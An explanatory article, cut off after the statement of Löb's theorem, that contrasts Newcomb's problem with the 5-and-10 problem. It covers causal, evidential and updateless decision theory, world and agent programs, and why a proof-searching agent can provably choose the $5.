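# The 5-and-10 problem in decision theory and how it differs from Newcomb's problem

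## The two problems and the ideas needed to state them

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose among actions, given what it wants and believes. Under most of its rules, the agent assigns a value to each available action and takes the one with the highest value. Newcomb's problem and the 5-and-10 problem are thought experiments that raise difficulties for this approach. In each, an agent chooses between two options involving money, and its own choice is one of the facts it may have to reason about. In Newcomb's problem someone else has predicted the choice, whereas in the 5-and-10 problem the agent can work it out for itself. The 5-and-10 problem is not a simplified version of Newcomb's problem, though the resemblance makes it easy to mistake it for one.

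### Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, an agent faces two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000, and the other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already forecast the choice and put the million in the opaque box if and only if it forecast one-boxing. The agent knows these rules and that the predictor has a good record, but it does not know the forecast.

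| | Predictor forecast one box | Predictor forecast both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the opaque box alone | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Taking both boxes pays $1,000 more in either column, and nothing the agent does now can change what the boxes contain. Yet most one-boxers get $1,000,000, and most two-boxers get $1,000. Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, set the predictor's accuracy at 90 percent to have a number for their calculations. The philosopher Robert Nozick, who first published the problem, gave no figure and wrote only of "enormous confidence" in the predictor. According to Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb’s paradox teach us?*, he specified high accuracy rather than certainty to rule out backward causation, in which the choice causes the earlier prediction.

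William Newcomb, a physicist, devised the problem about 1960. He never published it, but he discussed it at length with Nozick, the mathematician Martin Kruskal and Martin Gardner, a columnist at *Scientific American*. Nozick, whose essay on the problem appeared in 1969, found that nearly everyone thought the answer was obvious but that they split almost evenly over what it was. Benford, who worked with Newcomb, remembers that Newcomb's own answer was to take only the opaque box. Gardner later said that his column on the problem brought him more mail than any other.

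### The 5-and-10 problem

A $5 bill and a $10 bill lie on a table. The agent may take one of them and cares only about how much money it gets. There is no predictor and no hidden box, and the agent can see what each bill is worth.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of the difficulties that arise when an agent is part of the world it reasons about, uses this choice as its main illustration. They take it as obvious that the agent should pick the $10, but find it hard to explain how an agent that reasons about itself reliably does so. To compare the bills, the agent needs a value for taking each one. But if it can deduce which bill it will take, it knows that it will not take the other, and it must still work out what would follow if it did.

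The entry *5-and-10* (2026) on the wiki of LessWrong, the online forum where much of this literature first appeared, describes two informal versions of how this can go wrong. In one, the agent supposes that it takes the $5. It knows that it always takes the most money, so within that supposition $5 must be more than $10, and it concludes that it should take the $5. In the other, the agent correctly reasons that it would never take the $5, so "I take the $5" is false. In classical logic a false statement implies everything, including that taking the $5 brings a fortune, so the agent takes it. Whether an agent can make either mistake depends on what its designer allows it to deduce about itself.

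In a third version, which most of the formal work is about, the agent proves that taking the $10 would leave it with nothing, and so takes the $5. The proof is valid, for reasons that involve Löb's theorem, a result in logic.

People do not behave like this, though Demski and Garrabrant point out that people may hold equally odd beliefs about an option they are sure to refuse. Someone who asks herself what would happen if she took the $5 might answer that she would have to be blind. This belief is harmless because it concerns the worse option, and she still takes the $10. The formal agent can instead take the $5, know that it does, and hold an absurd belief about the $10, so further thought gives it no reason to change its mind.

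In Newcomb's problem, people disagree about which of two well-defined quantities to maximise: the expected payoff given that the agent performs an act, or the expected payoff from the act's effects. In the 5-and-10 problem, everyone agrees that $10 is best. The difficulty is how an agent that can deduce its own choice can give a sensible value to the option it will not take.

### What "if I take the $10" can mean

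To value an action, the agent needs a claim of the form "if I do this, that follows". Much of the argument in both problems is about how to read the "if", and there are three readings to distinguish.

**Conditional probability** is the probability of one thing given another. The probability of B given A is the probability that both hold divided by the probability that A holds:

P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A)

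In Schmidtz and Wright's version of Newcomb's problem, the probability that the predictor forecast one box, given that the agent takes one box, is 0.9. They credit the philosopher Isaac Levi with observing that "right 90 percent of the time" could just as naturally mean that the agent takes one box in 90 percent of the cases where the predictor forecast it, and that this second probability does not determine the first. The conditional probability of B given A is defined as the probability of both divided by the probability of A. When A has probability zero, this ratio is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. An agent that is certain it will not take the $10 therefore cannot use this definition to work out what would follow from taking it.

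**Material implication** is the logician's "if P then Q". It is false only when P is true and Q is false, so it is true whenever P is false. "If Paris is in Peru, then seven is an even number" is a true material implication because Paris is not in Peru. Suppose the agent takes the $5. Then "if the agent takes the $10, it gets $10" is true, but so are "if the agent takes the $10, it gets $0" and "if the agent takes the $10, it gets a million". An agent could therefore believe only true implications and still not know how much it would get by taking the $10.

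An **action counterfactual** is a statement of what would happen if the agent took a given action, including one it will not take. The $10 is the better choice in this sense because, if the agent had taken it, it would have had $10, not nothing. A comment on the LessWrong post *Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic* attributes the whole 5-and-10 problem to people using the logical "if" where they needed the counterfactual one. On that view, the fault is narrow and should not be hard to avoid. Demski and Garrabrant think the fault is broader. They use the term "spurious counterfactual" for the same failure in agents that do not reason by proof, so changing the logic would not be enough.

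An agent that is a deterministic program faces a further complication. If the program returns 5, its returning 5 is a mathematical fact, so supposing that it returns 10 means supposing something impossible. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, call such suppositions "counterpossibles" and argue that a decision theory for agents embedded in their environments has to make sense of them. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz doubts that the agent needs to suppose anything impossible. He is criticizing functional decision theory, a proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares on which an agent chooses the output of its own decision function. Schwarz suggests that the agent could simply suppose that it is the kind of agent who chooses the other option. Such agents could exist, so the supposition is an ordinary one. It becomes impossible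 only because Yudkowsky and Soares take the agent to be certain which theory it follows, and hold that certainty fixed in every supposition. If Schwarz is right, much of the difficulty comes from holding fixed what the agent knows about itself.

That knowledge is the agent's **self-model**, which is whatever it knows or can deduce about its own decision procedure, and so about its own choice. Demski and Garrabrant introduce the idea through a man playing a video game, who never has to think about himself because he is not in the game. An agent that is part of its world does have to think about itself, because its choice is a fact about that world. The usual theory of probability makes this harder because it assigns probability 1 to every logical truth. An agent that followed it and knew its own source code would be certain of its action before comparing its options. Newcomb's problem requires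 much less self-knowledge, since the predictor has a model of the agent but the agent may still be undecided.

### Three decision theories

Under **causal decision theory (CDT)**, an agent should choose the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed whatever the act does not cause. *Cheating Death in Damascus* counts something as an effect only if it depends on the act through physical causation. The forecast is already made when the agent chooses, so the choice cannot affect it, and a CDT agent takes both boxes.

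An agent following **evidential decision theory (EDT)** chooses the act with the highest expected payoff conditional on performing that act. One-boxing is good evidence that the million is there, so the agent takes only the opaque box.

**Updateless decision theory (UDT)** is a family of theories on which the agent chooses the output, or policy, of its decision procedure that leads to the best result wherever that procedure is run. It began with Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), which considers what follows when a decision procedure S returns one output rather than another. Every program that calls S will receive that output, and so will every program that calls a different procedure S′ that provably gives the same answers. The agent should therefore choose the output that makes all these programs, taken together, run best. If the predictor in Newcomb's problem made its forecast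 by running S or an equivalent procedure, then S's output also determines the forecast, and UDT takes one box.

Yudkowsky (2009), in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, which describes a close relative of UDT, explains this kind of dependence without causation using two pocket calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, both set to multiply 123 by 456. Anyone who sees 56,088 on the first can infer what the second displays sooner than light could travel between them, because both carry out the same computation. In a **Newcomb-like problem**, some feature of the world that affects the payoff is correlated with the agent's choice, or depends on the agent's decision procedure in this way, without being caused by the act.

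In Dai's theory, the agent has to work out what would follow from each possible output. Dai assumed a "mathematical intuition subroutine" would do this, but acknowledged that he had not specified how it would work. The 5-and-10 problem came out of attempts to fill that gap.

### A decision problem as two programs

Slepnev (2010), in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, made Dai's picture exact enough to prove theorems about. He wrote a decision problem as two short programs. In the notation that later became common, the agent program A returns an action, and the world program U contains or calls A and returns the payoff. Each program can refer to its own source code and the other's through a standard programming technique called quining. Neither has any random element, and U takes no input, so U's output is determined before anyone runs it. Nesov (2010), in *Controlling Constant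 Programs*, singled out this feature as counterintuitive. The agent nevertheless "controls" U in the sense that what U returns depends on what A returns.

The world program for the 5-and-10 problem, as Demski and Garrabrant write it, returns whatever A returns:

```
U():
    if A() = 10:  return 10
    if A() = 5:   return 5
```

Slepnev's program for Newcomb's problem, lightly rewritten, is only a little longer. Here A returns 1 for the opaque box alone and 2 for both boxes:

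```
U():
    if A() = 1:  opaque = 1,000,000      (the forecast)
    if A() = 2:  opaque = 0
    if A() = 1:  return opaque           (the choice)
    if A() = 2:  return opaque + 1,000
```

This predictor runs the agent's own code, so it never errs, and two of the four cells in the payoff table can no longer occur. The programs also differ in that the second uses A twice, once as the predictor's model and once as the agent that acts, while the first uses it only as the agent. Demski and Garrabrant describe the 5-and-10 problem as that of cutting a single agent-shaped piece out of the world so that the rest becomes a function of the action. They describe Newcomb-like problems as what happens when the world contains several such pieces.

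Slepnev also proposed an agent that searches for proofs, up to some maximum length, of statements of the form "if A returns this action, U returns that payoff", and then takes the action with the highest payoff it has found. On Newcomb's problem, it easily proves that taking one box yields $1,000,000 and taking both yields $1,000, so it takes one box. But the "if" in those statements is material implication.

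A comment beneath the post gave an early warning that an agent could choose badly if it relied on a source of probabilities instead of proofs. In the commenter's example, the world pays 1,000 for action 1 and 5 for action 2. The source assigns 99 percent probability to "action 1 implies a payoff of 1" and 99 percent to "action 2 implies a payoff of 5", so the agent takes action 2 and gets 5. Both statements are true, the first because the agent never took action 1. Checking whether the statements are true therefore would not show that anything was wrong with the source. The commenter doubted that the proof-based version would have the same problem.

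Slepnev's *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (March 2012) credited Benja Fallenstein with first pointing out that spurious proofs endanger UDT, and gave the formal example that others had asked for. In this example, the world program pays 5 for one action and 10 otherwise. The agent acts on any valid proof, supplied from outside, that a certain action is best. A suitably chosen proof makes it choose the action that pays 5.

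The problem had its present name by December 2013, when Fallenstein described it in *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism* after a workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation in Berkeley. Fallenstein traced the problem to the comparison between actions. An agent that accepts any payoff of at least 7 can act as soon as it proves, for some action, "if I take this action, I get at least 7". It then takes that action, which makes the "if" part true, so it gets the payoff. An agent that wants the highest payoff must also assign payoffs to the actions it doesn't take. For those actions the "if" part is false, so the statement is true whatever payoff it names. The same problem affects an agent that takes a default action unless it can prove that another is better. If its default is to take the $10, it can still prove that taking the $10 yields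 1 and so take the $5, which makes the proved statement true because the agent doesn't take the $10.

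## How to analyse Newcomb's problem

The payoff table for Newcomb's problem has a row for each act and a column for each prediction, and nobody disputes the four payoffs. To rank the acts, the agent also needs probabilities for the columns. EDT and CDT disagree about whether those probabilities may differ between rows.

### The calculation under EDT

Under EDT they may differ, because the agent's act is evidence about the forecast. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Newcomb’s Problem* (2019), a set of lecture notes, gives the general formula. The expected value of an act A is the value of each outcome weighted by the probability of the relevant state S, given that the agent chooses A:

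EV(A) = v(A and S1) × P(S1 | A) + v(A and S2) × P(S2 | A) + …

Let p be the predictor's accuracy, and assume that it is the same whichever act the agent performs. Then:

EV(one box) = 1,000,000 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = 1,000,000p

EV(both boxes) = 1,001,000 × (1 − p) + 1,000 × p = 1,000,000(1 − p) + 1,000

The two are equal when p is 0.5005, and above that figure one-boxing has the higher value.

| Accuracy p | One box | Both boxes |
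|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 0.5005 | $500,500 | $500,500 |
| 0.9 | $900,000 | $101,000 |
| 0.99 | $990,000 | $11,000 |

The threshold is so close to 0.5 because the hidden prize is a thousand times the visible one. With a hidden prize of M and a visible prize of K, the threshold is 1/2 + K/(2M), so increasing the visible prize to $500,000 would raise it to 0.75.

The lecture notes raise the question of whether a predictor with 99 percent accuracy could exist, but EDT recommends one-boxing even with a less accurate predictor. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) points out that people are predictable enough in simpler games, citing an online rock-paper-scissors program that had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds and won 61 percent more often than it lost. A predictor with a comparable edge in Newcomb's problem would be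 well above the accuracy at which EDT recommends one-boxing.

### The dominance argument for CDT

Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, write the two theories so that they differ in a single term. They divide the features of the world into upstream factors K, which the act does not influence, and downstream factors C, which it does. With u for the value of an outcome, the formulas are:

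EDT: V(A) = Σ_K P(K | A) Σ_C P(C | K, A) u(K, C, A)

CDT: U(A) = Σ_K P(K) Σ_C P(C | K, A) u(K, C, A)

In Newcomb's problem, the forecast and the contents of the opaque box are both upstream of the act. The forecast and the act together determine the payoff, so the inner sum is a single cell of the payoff table. Evidential and causal decision theory therefore differ only in whether they weight these payoffs by P(K | A) or by P(K).

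Write q for the probability that the million is in the box. For a CDT agent q is the same in both rows:

U(one box) = 1,000,000q

U(both boxes) = 1,000,000q + 1,000

Taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking one for every value of q, so the agent can rank its acts without knowing q. According to the dominance argument, the agent should take both boxes because that act is better in every column.

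The argument depends on how one draws the columns. Schmidtz and Wright redraw them according to whether the predictor is right:

| | Predictor is right | Predictor is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the opaque box alone | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

Now neither row is better in both columns, and with a 90 percent predictor the first column looks more likely. A causal decision theorist has a reason to prefer the original columns, because the agent's act cannot change the forecast but does help to make the predictor right or wrong. For example, if the predictor has forecast one box, taking both makes the forecast false. Both sides accept that dominance reasoning is safe only when the columns do not depend on the act. Causal decision theorists take "depend" to mean causal influence, while evidential decision theorists take it to mean any difference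 in probability.

Schmidtz and Wright would take both boxes if they knew that their choice had no influence on the contents, but they think that an agent who is unsure of this has reason to take only one. Suppose the agent gives probability c to the hypothesis that its choice determines the contents. One-boxing gains $999,000 if the hypothesis is true and loses $1,000 if it is false, so even a CDT agent should take one box once c exceeds one in a thousand. Anyone who slightly suspects backward causation when reporting an intuition about Newcomb's problem may therefore be answering a different question.

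### Why the agent's output counts twice

Slepnev's world program for the problem is easier to compare with the payoff table if each use of the agent has its own name:

```
U():
    forecast = A()
    act      = A()
    if forecast = 1:  opaque = 1,000,000
    if forecast = 2:  opaque = 0
    if act = 1:  return opaque
    if act = 2:  return opaque + 1,000
```

To work out what would happen if the agent took one box, we have to decide which lines to change. CDT changes only the second line, whereas UDT changes both because they run the same procedure.

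| What varies | Output 1 (one box) | Output 2 (both boxes) |
|---|---|---|
| The act, with a forecast of one box | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| The act, with a forecast of both boxes | $0 | $1,000 |
| The forecast and the act together | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

The first two rows are the columns of the ordinary payoff table, and two-boxing pays more in both. In the third row, one-boxing pays more. The predictor here never errs. If an extra step reversed its forecast one time in a hundred, the expected payoffs in the third row would be $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing, which are EDT's figures for p = 0.99.

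The two calls need not look alike, because Dai's theory also covers equivalent procedures. A participant in the discussion beneath *What a reduction of “could” could look like* points out that the world program might not contain the agent's own code, only other programs that provably give the same output, and the agent could still reason about what its choice implies for the payoff. This dependence of the payoff on the choice makes a problem Newcomb-like, however many times the letter A occurs.

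The prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy has the same dependence without any predictor. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, and neither sees the other's choice. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000, and if both defect, each gets $1,000. A player who defects against a cooperator gets $1,001,000, and the cooperator gets nothing. For either player this is Newcomb's table, with the other player's choice in place of the forecast. When the players are copies of one deterministic program with the same inputs, a CDT agent holds the copy's choice fixed and defects, because defecting pays $1,000 more whatever the copy does. The copy reasons identically, so each gets $1,000. An EDT agent that knows it faces a copy is certain that the copy will match its choice, so it cooperates. A UDT agent cooperates because one output settles both choices. Each of these agents gets $1,000,000.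 The copies can choose at the same moment, so the puzzle doesn't require an earlier forecast.

Real partners are similar to each other but not exact copies. Schmidtz and Wright consider a partner who is likely to reach the same conclusion by the same reasoning. They think cooperating for that reason is an error, since one player's act does not influence the other's decision. A defender of UDT would agree about the act but reply that the shared reasoning influences both decisions. It is unclear how far this reply extends from exact copies to people who merely think alike, and this matters for any everyday application. In *Newcomb's Problem*, a review of a collection of essays, Spencer suggests that realistic cases might arise in monetary policy, first-past-the-post elections and prisoner's dilemmas.

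### The case for two boxes

Two-boxers usually end up poorer than one-boxers, which prompts the standard taunt, "Why ain'cha rich?" They reply that one-boxers had better options. If the predictor expected an agent to take both boxes, that agent chooses between nothing and $1,000, and takes the $1,000. If the predictor expected an agent to take one box, that agent chooses between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, and takes the $1,000,000. Neither agent could have taken the sum the other got, so comparing their winnings does not show who chose better.

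*The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* quotes at length from the philosopher James Joyce's defence of CDT. Joyce grants that it would have been better to be the one-boxing type, but denies that this is a reason to take one box when the choice comes. He distinguishes the "auspiciousness" of an act, its value as a piece of news, from its "efficacy", its value as a means of bringing things about. A two-boxer who woke with no memory of the choice would hope to learn that she had taken one box, because then she would almost certainly be rich. She can hope for this and still think that taking both was right. Joyce thinks people feel torn over the problem because taking one box is more auspicious but taking both is more efficacious, and that people should always choose how to act by efficacy.

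Nozick described a case in which choosing an act because it would be good news looks plainly foolish. Joe knows that his father is either Stu, who died of an inheritable disease, or Tom, who did not. Stu's disease was genetically linked to a propensity for academic life. Joe would rather be an academic, but he reasons that if he becomes an athlete, he is less likely to be Stu's son and so less likely to fall ill. Nozick thought it would be "wild" to choose a career on that basis, since nothing Joe does now can change who his father was. Two-boxers ask why, if Joe should ignore the correlation, the agent in Newcomb's problem should not do the same.

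We also have a general reason to distrust arguments from winnings. Oesterheld and Conitzer concede that for any decision theory, one can invent a problem that pays people for following a different one. Greene's *Success-First Decision Theories* (2018) takes such arguments seriously but still concludes that evidential decision theorists' winnings do not vindicate their theory, because their success does not generalise beyond Newcomb problems.

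### The case for one box

Both sides accept that one-boxers average $900,000 and two-boxers $101,000 when the predictor is 90 percent accurate, and everyone knows this before choosing. One-boxers argue that if a decision theory is meant to get the agent what it wants, a theory whose followers reliably and foreseeably get less seems to have failed. *Newcomb University*, a satirical dialogue, illustrates this argument with a team of shock-avoidance experts who put their fingers in electrical outlets and get shocked, while children, animals and freshmen stay safe.

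This argument has not settled the matter because two-boxers reply that one-boxers simply had better options. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore look for a case in which a CDT agent could lose nothing but still chooses an option that loses money on average. A seller offers two boxes, B1 and B2, at $1 each, and the buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not buy. Both believe her prediction is 75 percent accurate. The box the buyer chooses holds $3 with probability 0.25, so a purchase is worth 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25 on average, and an EDT agent therefore buys nothing.

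A CDT agent does buy. Let p0, p1 and p2 be the probabilities it gives to the seller's having predicted no purchase, B1 and B2. They add up to 1. B1 contains money if the seller predicted no purchase or B2, and B2 contains money if she predicted no purchase or B1. Adding the probabilities for the two boxes gives:

(p0 + p2) + (p0 + p1) = 1 + p0

The sum is at least 1, so at least one box contains $3 with probability 1/2 or more. A CDT agent holds that probability fixed while it considers buying that box, so it expects to gain at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50. It buys the box, but as soon as it has chosen, it expects to have lost money.

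A second version makes the loss certain. On Monday, after making her prediction, the seller offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. The buyer cannot bind itself on Monday to refuse on Tuesday. It knows that it will buy a box and expects to lose $0.25, so it pays the $0.20, although turning down both offers would have cost nothing. An agent that followed EDT on Monday and knew that it would follow CDT on Tuesday would also pay, so the loss comes from the purchase the agent expects to make on Tuesday.

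The seller needs very little accuracy, which weakens the defence that she could not predict a buyer who follows CDT. A seller who is right with probability 1/2 + ε can still profit if she replaces the $3 with an amount between $2 and $2/(1 − 2ε). If the buyer is a deterministic program and the seller has its source code, she can predict it perfectly. A buyer who tosses a coin she cannot predict is safer, but under CDT tossing it is never strictly better than simply choosing, and a seller who sees the buyer toss it can empty both boxes. CDT's supporters could also revise it to avoid these losses while keeping two-boxing. Oesterheld and Conitzer list this response, so their argument counts more directly against standard CDT than for taking one box.

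EDT can also recommend paying for nothing. The philosopher David Lewis charged that it leads to an irrational policy of "managing the news" and so "commends the ostrich as rational". Isaacs and Levinstein think he was right about EDT but wrong to base the charge on Newcomb's problem, and they offer another case. Captors have tossed a fair coin, and if it landed tails they will torture their prisoner, John. In each of two rounds a light flashes, red for tails or green for heads, and it matches the coin 90 percent of the time. Whenever John sees red, he may pay $1 to make any later light red regardless of the coin. The captors erase his memory after each decision, and he is certain that he always decides the same way when he sees red.

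John sees red. If he does not pay, his probability of torture is 0.9. If he pays, the two lights are either red then red or green then red. After a first red, the second light is rigged and gives him no information, so the probability stays at 0.9. After a first green, he had no chance to rig anything, and the two genuine lights conflict, so the probability is 0.5. John does not know which round he is in, so his overall probability of torture conditional on paying is between 0.5 and 0.9. An EDT agent therefore pays, even though paying only makes the light less informative. The result relies on a contested view of how people should revise their beliefs when they may have lost memories, as Isaacs and Levinstein acknowledge.

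Functional decision theory agrees with CDT that John should not pay, but it agrees with EDT about Newcomb's problem. As Isaacs and Levinstein present it, its formula is the same as CDT's except that it draws the line between upstream and downstream at the agent's decision procedure instead of at the act. A reliable forecast reflects what the procedure outputs, so it is downstream of the procedure even though it comes before the act. The coin that decides John's fate is upstream of both the procedure and the act. UDT favours one box for much the same reason. This reasoning seems the best argument for one-boxing, because it does not treat every correlation as a reason to act. A causal decision theorist can still object that it relies on the wrong counterfactuals, and perhaps on bad metaphysics, since an abstract procedure does not cause anything in the ordinary sense. Functional decision theory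 also needs an account of what would follow if a fixed procedure gave a different output from the one it actually gives.

### How people choose

Philosophers remain divided on Newcomb's problem. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* for 2020 show that 39.0 percent of 1,071 respondents accepted or leaned towards two boxes, 31.2 percent accepted or leaned towards one, and 30.8 percent gave some other answer. Another 714 people skipped the question or were not familiar enough with it. Decision theorists favoured two boxes by a much wider margin. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, a separate analysis of the same survey, reports that 73 percent of 48 decision theorists favoured two boxes and 21 percent favoured one.

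In early polls outside philosophy, most people preferred to take one box. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* collects the results. Of 652 *Scientific American* readers who sent in a choice in 1974, 483 would have taken one box. MacCrimmon and Larson found the same preference in 17 of 19 participants in 1979, and Shafir and Tversky in 26 of 40 in 1992. Shafir and Tversky had made the predictor a computer program, to discourage the idea that the choice could affect the earlier forecast. They attributed the remaining one-boxing to "quasi-magical thinking", in which people act as if they held a magical belief they would not endorse.

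The same paper adds two newer studies. Most participants took one box in the first and both boxes in the second. The paper attributes the difference to the second study doing more to rule out backward causation. That fits the arithmetic above, on which a one-in-a-thousand suspicion of influence is enough to justify one-boxing. The paper also tested whether ordinary two-boxers draw Joyce's distinction between good news and good choices, and found that they do not. The distinction may still justify taking both boxes, but it does not seem to be why most people do so.

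### What the agent has to know about itself

An agent doesn't need a model of itself to analyse Newcomb's problem. None of the calculations used a probability that the agent will take one box. EDT needs the probability of each forecast given each act, which an undecided agent can get from the predictor's record alone. In CDT, the $1,000 difference between the acts is the same whatever the agent expects itself to do. In Slepnev's version, the agent could read its own source code, but the statements linking each act to its payoff follow from the world program without that code.

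Self-knowledge can still change what an EDT agent does, as the **smoking lesion** problem shows. In this problem, a lesion (a defective gene in Schmidtz and Wright's version) causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke, but smoking does not cause cancer. The agent enjoys smoking but cares much more about avoiding cancer. A CDT agent smokes, since abstaining would not protect it. An EDT agent apparently abstains because smoking is evidence of the lesion, and most people find this as misguided as Joe's choice of career.

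The **tickle defence** of EDT denies that the agent would abstain. Suppose that the lesion leads people to smoke by giving them an urge, the "tickle", which they can feel. An agent that notices the urge already has the bad news, and going on to smoke adds nothing to it. In symbols:

P(cancer | smokes, urge) = P(cancer | abstains, urge)

Some invented figures show how this can be true despite a strong overall correlation. Among 100 people with the urge, 80 smoke and 20 do not, and half of the smokers and half of the non-smokers get cancer. Among 100 people without the urge, 20 smoke and 80 do not, and a tenth of each group get cancer. Overall, 42 percent of smokers and 18 percent of non-smokers get cancer. But for someone who knows whether she has the urge, smoking does not change the probability of cancer, so an EDT agent with that knowledge smokes. The philosopher Ellery Eells developed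 a more general form of the argument in the early 1980s. He argued that if a hidden cause can influence a rational choice only through the agent's beliefs and desires, then an agent that knows its beliefs and desires gets no further evidence about the cause from its choice.

The main objection is that real agents may not know themselves so well. If the lesion works through motives that the agent cannot detect, or if the agent misjudges how strong its urge is, smoking would still be evidence of cancer. Lewis argued that a decision theory should also give good advice to people who lack this self-knowledge. The defence shows that EDT is right for agents with enough insight into themselves, but the original objection still applies to everyone else.

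The defence has an awkward consequence for one-boxers too. If the predictor used only a personality test and the agent knew its own score, the act would give no further evidence about the forecast, and an EDT agent would take both boxes. If the predictor instead ran the agent's whole decision procedure, the forecast would depend on the procedure's output, so the agent would have to know that output and not just its own inclinations. But an agent certain of its output gives its other option probability zero, and EDT's formula is undefined for that option.

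## How an agent can prove that it should take the $5

EDT cannot assign a value to an option that the agent is certain not to take, because doing so would require dividing by zero. An agent that reasons by proof avoids that division, but if it will not take the $10, every implication that begins "if the agent takes the $10" is true, whatever payoff follows. Whether this leads to a bad choice depends on which of these implications the agent can prove and how it uses them.

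### The two informal versions

Both informal versions of the 5-and-10 problem start from the agent's confidence that it chooses well. In one, the agent supposes that it takes the $5 and infers that the $5 must be worth more than the $10. In the other, it knows that it takes the better-paying option and sees that $10 is more than $5, so it can deduce that it will not take the $5. Anything then follows from the supposition that it does take the $5.

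A commenter beneath *What a reduction of “could” could look like* tried to write this confidence down as an axiom. If one action implies a higher payoff than another, the axiom runs, the agent does not take the other. A reply objected that the proposed axioms contradict each other. In the 5-and-10 problem the contradiction takes five lines, with "→" for material implication:

1. A = 5 → U = 5, and A = 10 → U = 10, from the world program.
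2. A ≠ 5, by the axiom, because 10 is more than 5.
3. A = 5 → U = 1,000, because A = 5 is false.
4. A ≠ 10, by the axiom, because 1,000 is more than 10.
5. The agent takes neither bill, although it must take one.

Lines 1 and 2 are sensible reasoning, and line 3 is the second informal mistake. The reply concluded that the theory in which the agent looks for arguments should not include the rules for turning those arguments into actions. A designer can block both informal versions by following this advice and not letting the agent assume that it chooses well. A comment on the forum post *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* adds that "I know that I'm a money-optimizer" is a claim about behaviour, not a mathematical statement. An agent that took the $5 would learn that the claim was false.

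Without the axiom, the agent can still learn about itself by reading its own source code. The code makes the agent's action depend on which implications the agent finds proofs of, rather than on which implications are true, as the axiom did. This removes the contradiction but does not ensure that the agent takes the $10.

### Why Slepnev thought false premises were harmless

Slepnev's 2010 proof-searching agent has no advance knowledge of the world program, and it chooses an action only after its search ends. In any implication about an action the agent doesn't take, the "if" part is false. Slepnev argued that this does no harm, because the agent makes the "if" part true for the implication it acts on. For example, if it has proved "A = 10 → U = 10" and returns 10, then U does return 10.

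He also answered the worry that a false "if" part implies everything. Suppose the agent could prove that it will not return 5. It could then prove that returning 5 yields a million, and since a million would be the highest payoff it had found, it would return 5. Its proof system would have proved a falsehood about a simple computation, which a consistent system of this kind cannot do. So the agent does not find a proof that rules out one of its own actions, or the absurd implications that depend on such a proof.

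A commenter spelled out the argument for Newcomb's problem. If the agent takes action x instead of action y, the best payoff it proves for x must be at least as high as the best it proves for y, or it would have taken y. If it could prove two different payoffs for y, taking y would imply a contradiction, and the agent could prove any payoff for y, including one higher than the best for x. That is impossible, so the agent can prove only the one correct payoff for each action, and it takes one box.

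Another reader asked why the agent cannot follow the same argument, conclude that it will not take both boxes, and so bring the contradiction back. The argument assumes that the agent's proof system is consistent, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. People outside the problem can assume that the system is consistent, so they can predict the agent when it cannot predict itself.

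The argument establishes the payoff only for the action that the agent takes. Suppose the agent has proved "A = 1 → U = 5" and "A = 2 → U = 1,000". It will return 2 and get 1,000, but as a commenter observed, the argument does not show that it would have got 5 by returning 1. This is not a problem for Slepnev's agent, because it collects every proof within its limit before it acts. If it could prove an absurdly low payoff for the $10 on the ground that it will not take the $10, it could prove an absurdly high one just as easily. An agent that acts on a single comparison does not have this protection.

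### An agent that takes the $10 by default

Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent of this kind. The world program returns whatever the agent returns, as before, and the agent is the following program:

```
A():
    search, up to a fixed limit, for proofs of sentences of the form
        "(A() = 5 → U() = x) and (A() = 10 → U() = y)"
        with x and y drawn from 0, 5 and 10
    if the search finds a proof with x > y:  return 5
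    otherwise:                               return 10
```

The search covers nine sentences, one for each pair of values. The pair x = 5, y = 10 gives the sentence that most naturally describes the situation. The agent does not need to prove that sentence, because the last line makes it take the $10 by default. The line above makes it take the $5 only if it finds a proof that taking the $5 pays more.

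Only three pairs have x greater than y: 5 and 0, 10 and 0, and 10 and 5. A system that proves only truths cannot prove the sentences for the last two. If the agent found a proof of either, it would return 5 and receive 5, and so "A() = 5 → U() = 10" would be false. That leaves one sentence, which we can call P:

P: (A() = 5 → U() = 5) and (A() = 10 → U() = 0)

In words, P is "if the agent returns 5, then U returns 5, and if the agent returns 10, then U returns 0". If the agent returns 10, P is false, because U then returns 10 rather than 0. If the agent returns 5, P is true, because U does return 5 and the second half of P is true whenever its "if" part is false. P is therefore true exactly when the agent takes the $5.

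The agent takes the $10 unless it finds a proof that taking the $5 is better. If the search is long enough, it always finds such a proof and takes the $5, even though one would expect no such proof to exist.

### Löb's theorem

The agent's proofs belong to a formal system, which consists of axioms and rules for deriving sentences from them. The system has to be strong enough for arithmetic. It can then express facts about programs and about its own proofs, since we can encode both as numbers. Write □P for "P is provable in the system". Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955, is that if the system proves "□P → P", it proves P. In symbols:

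□(□P → P) → □P

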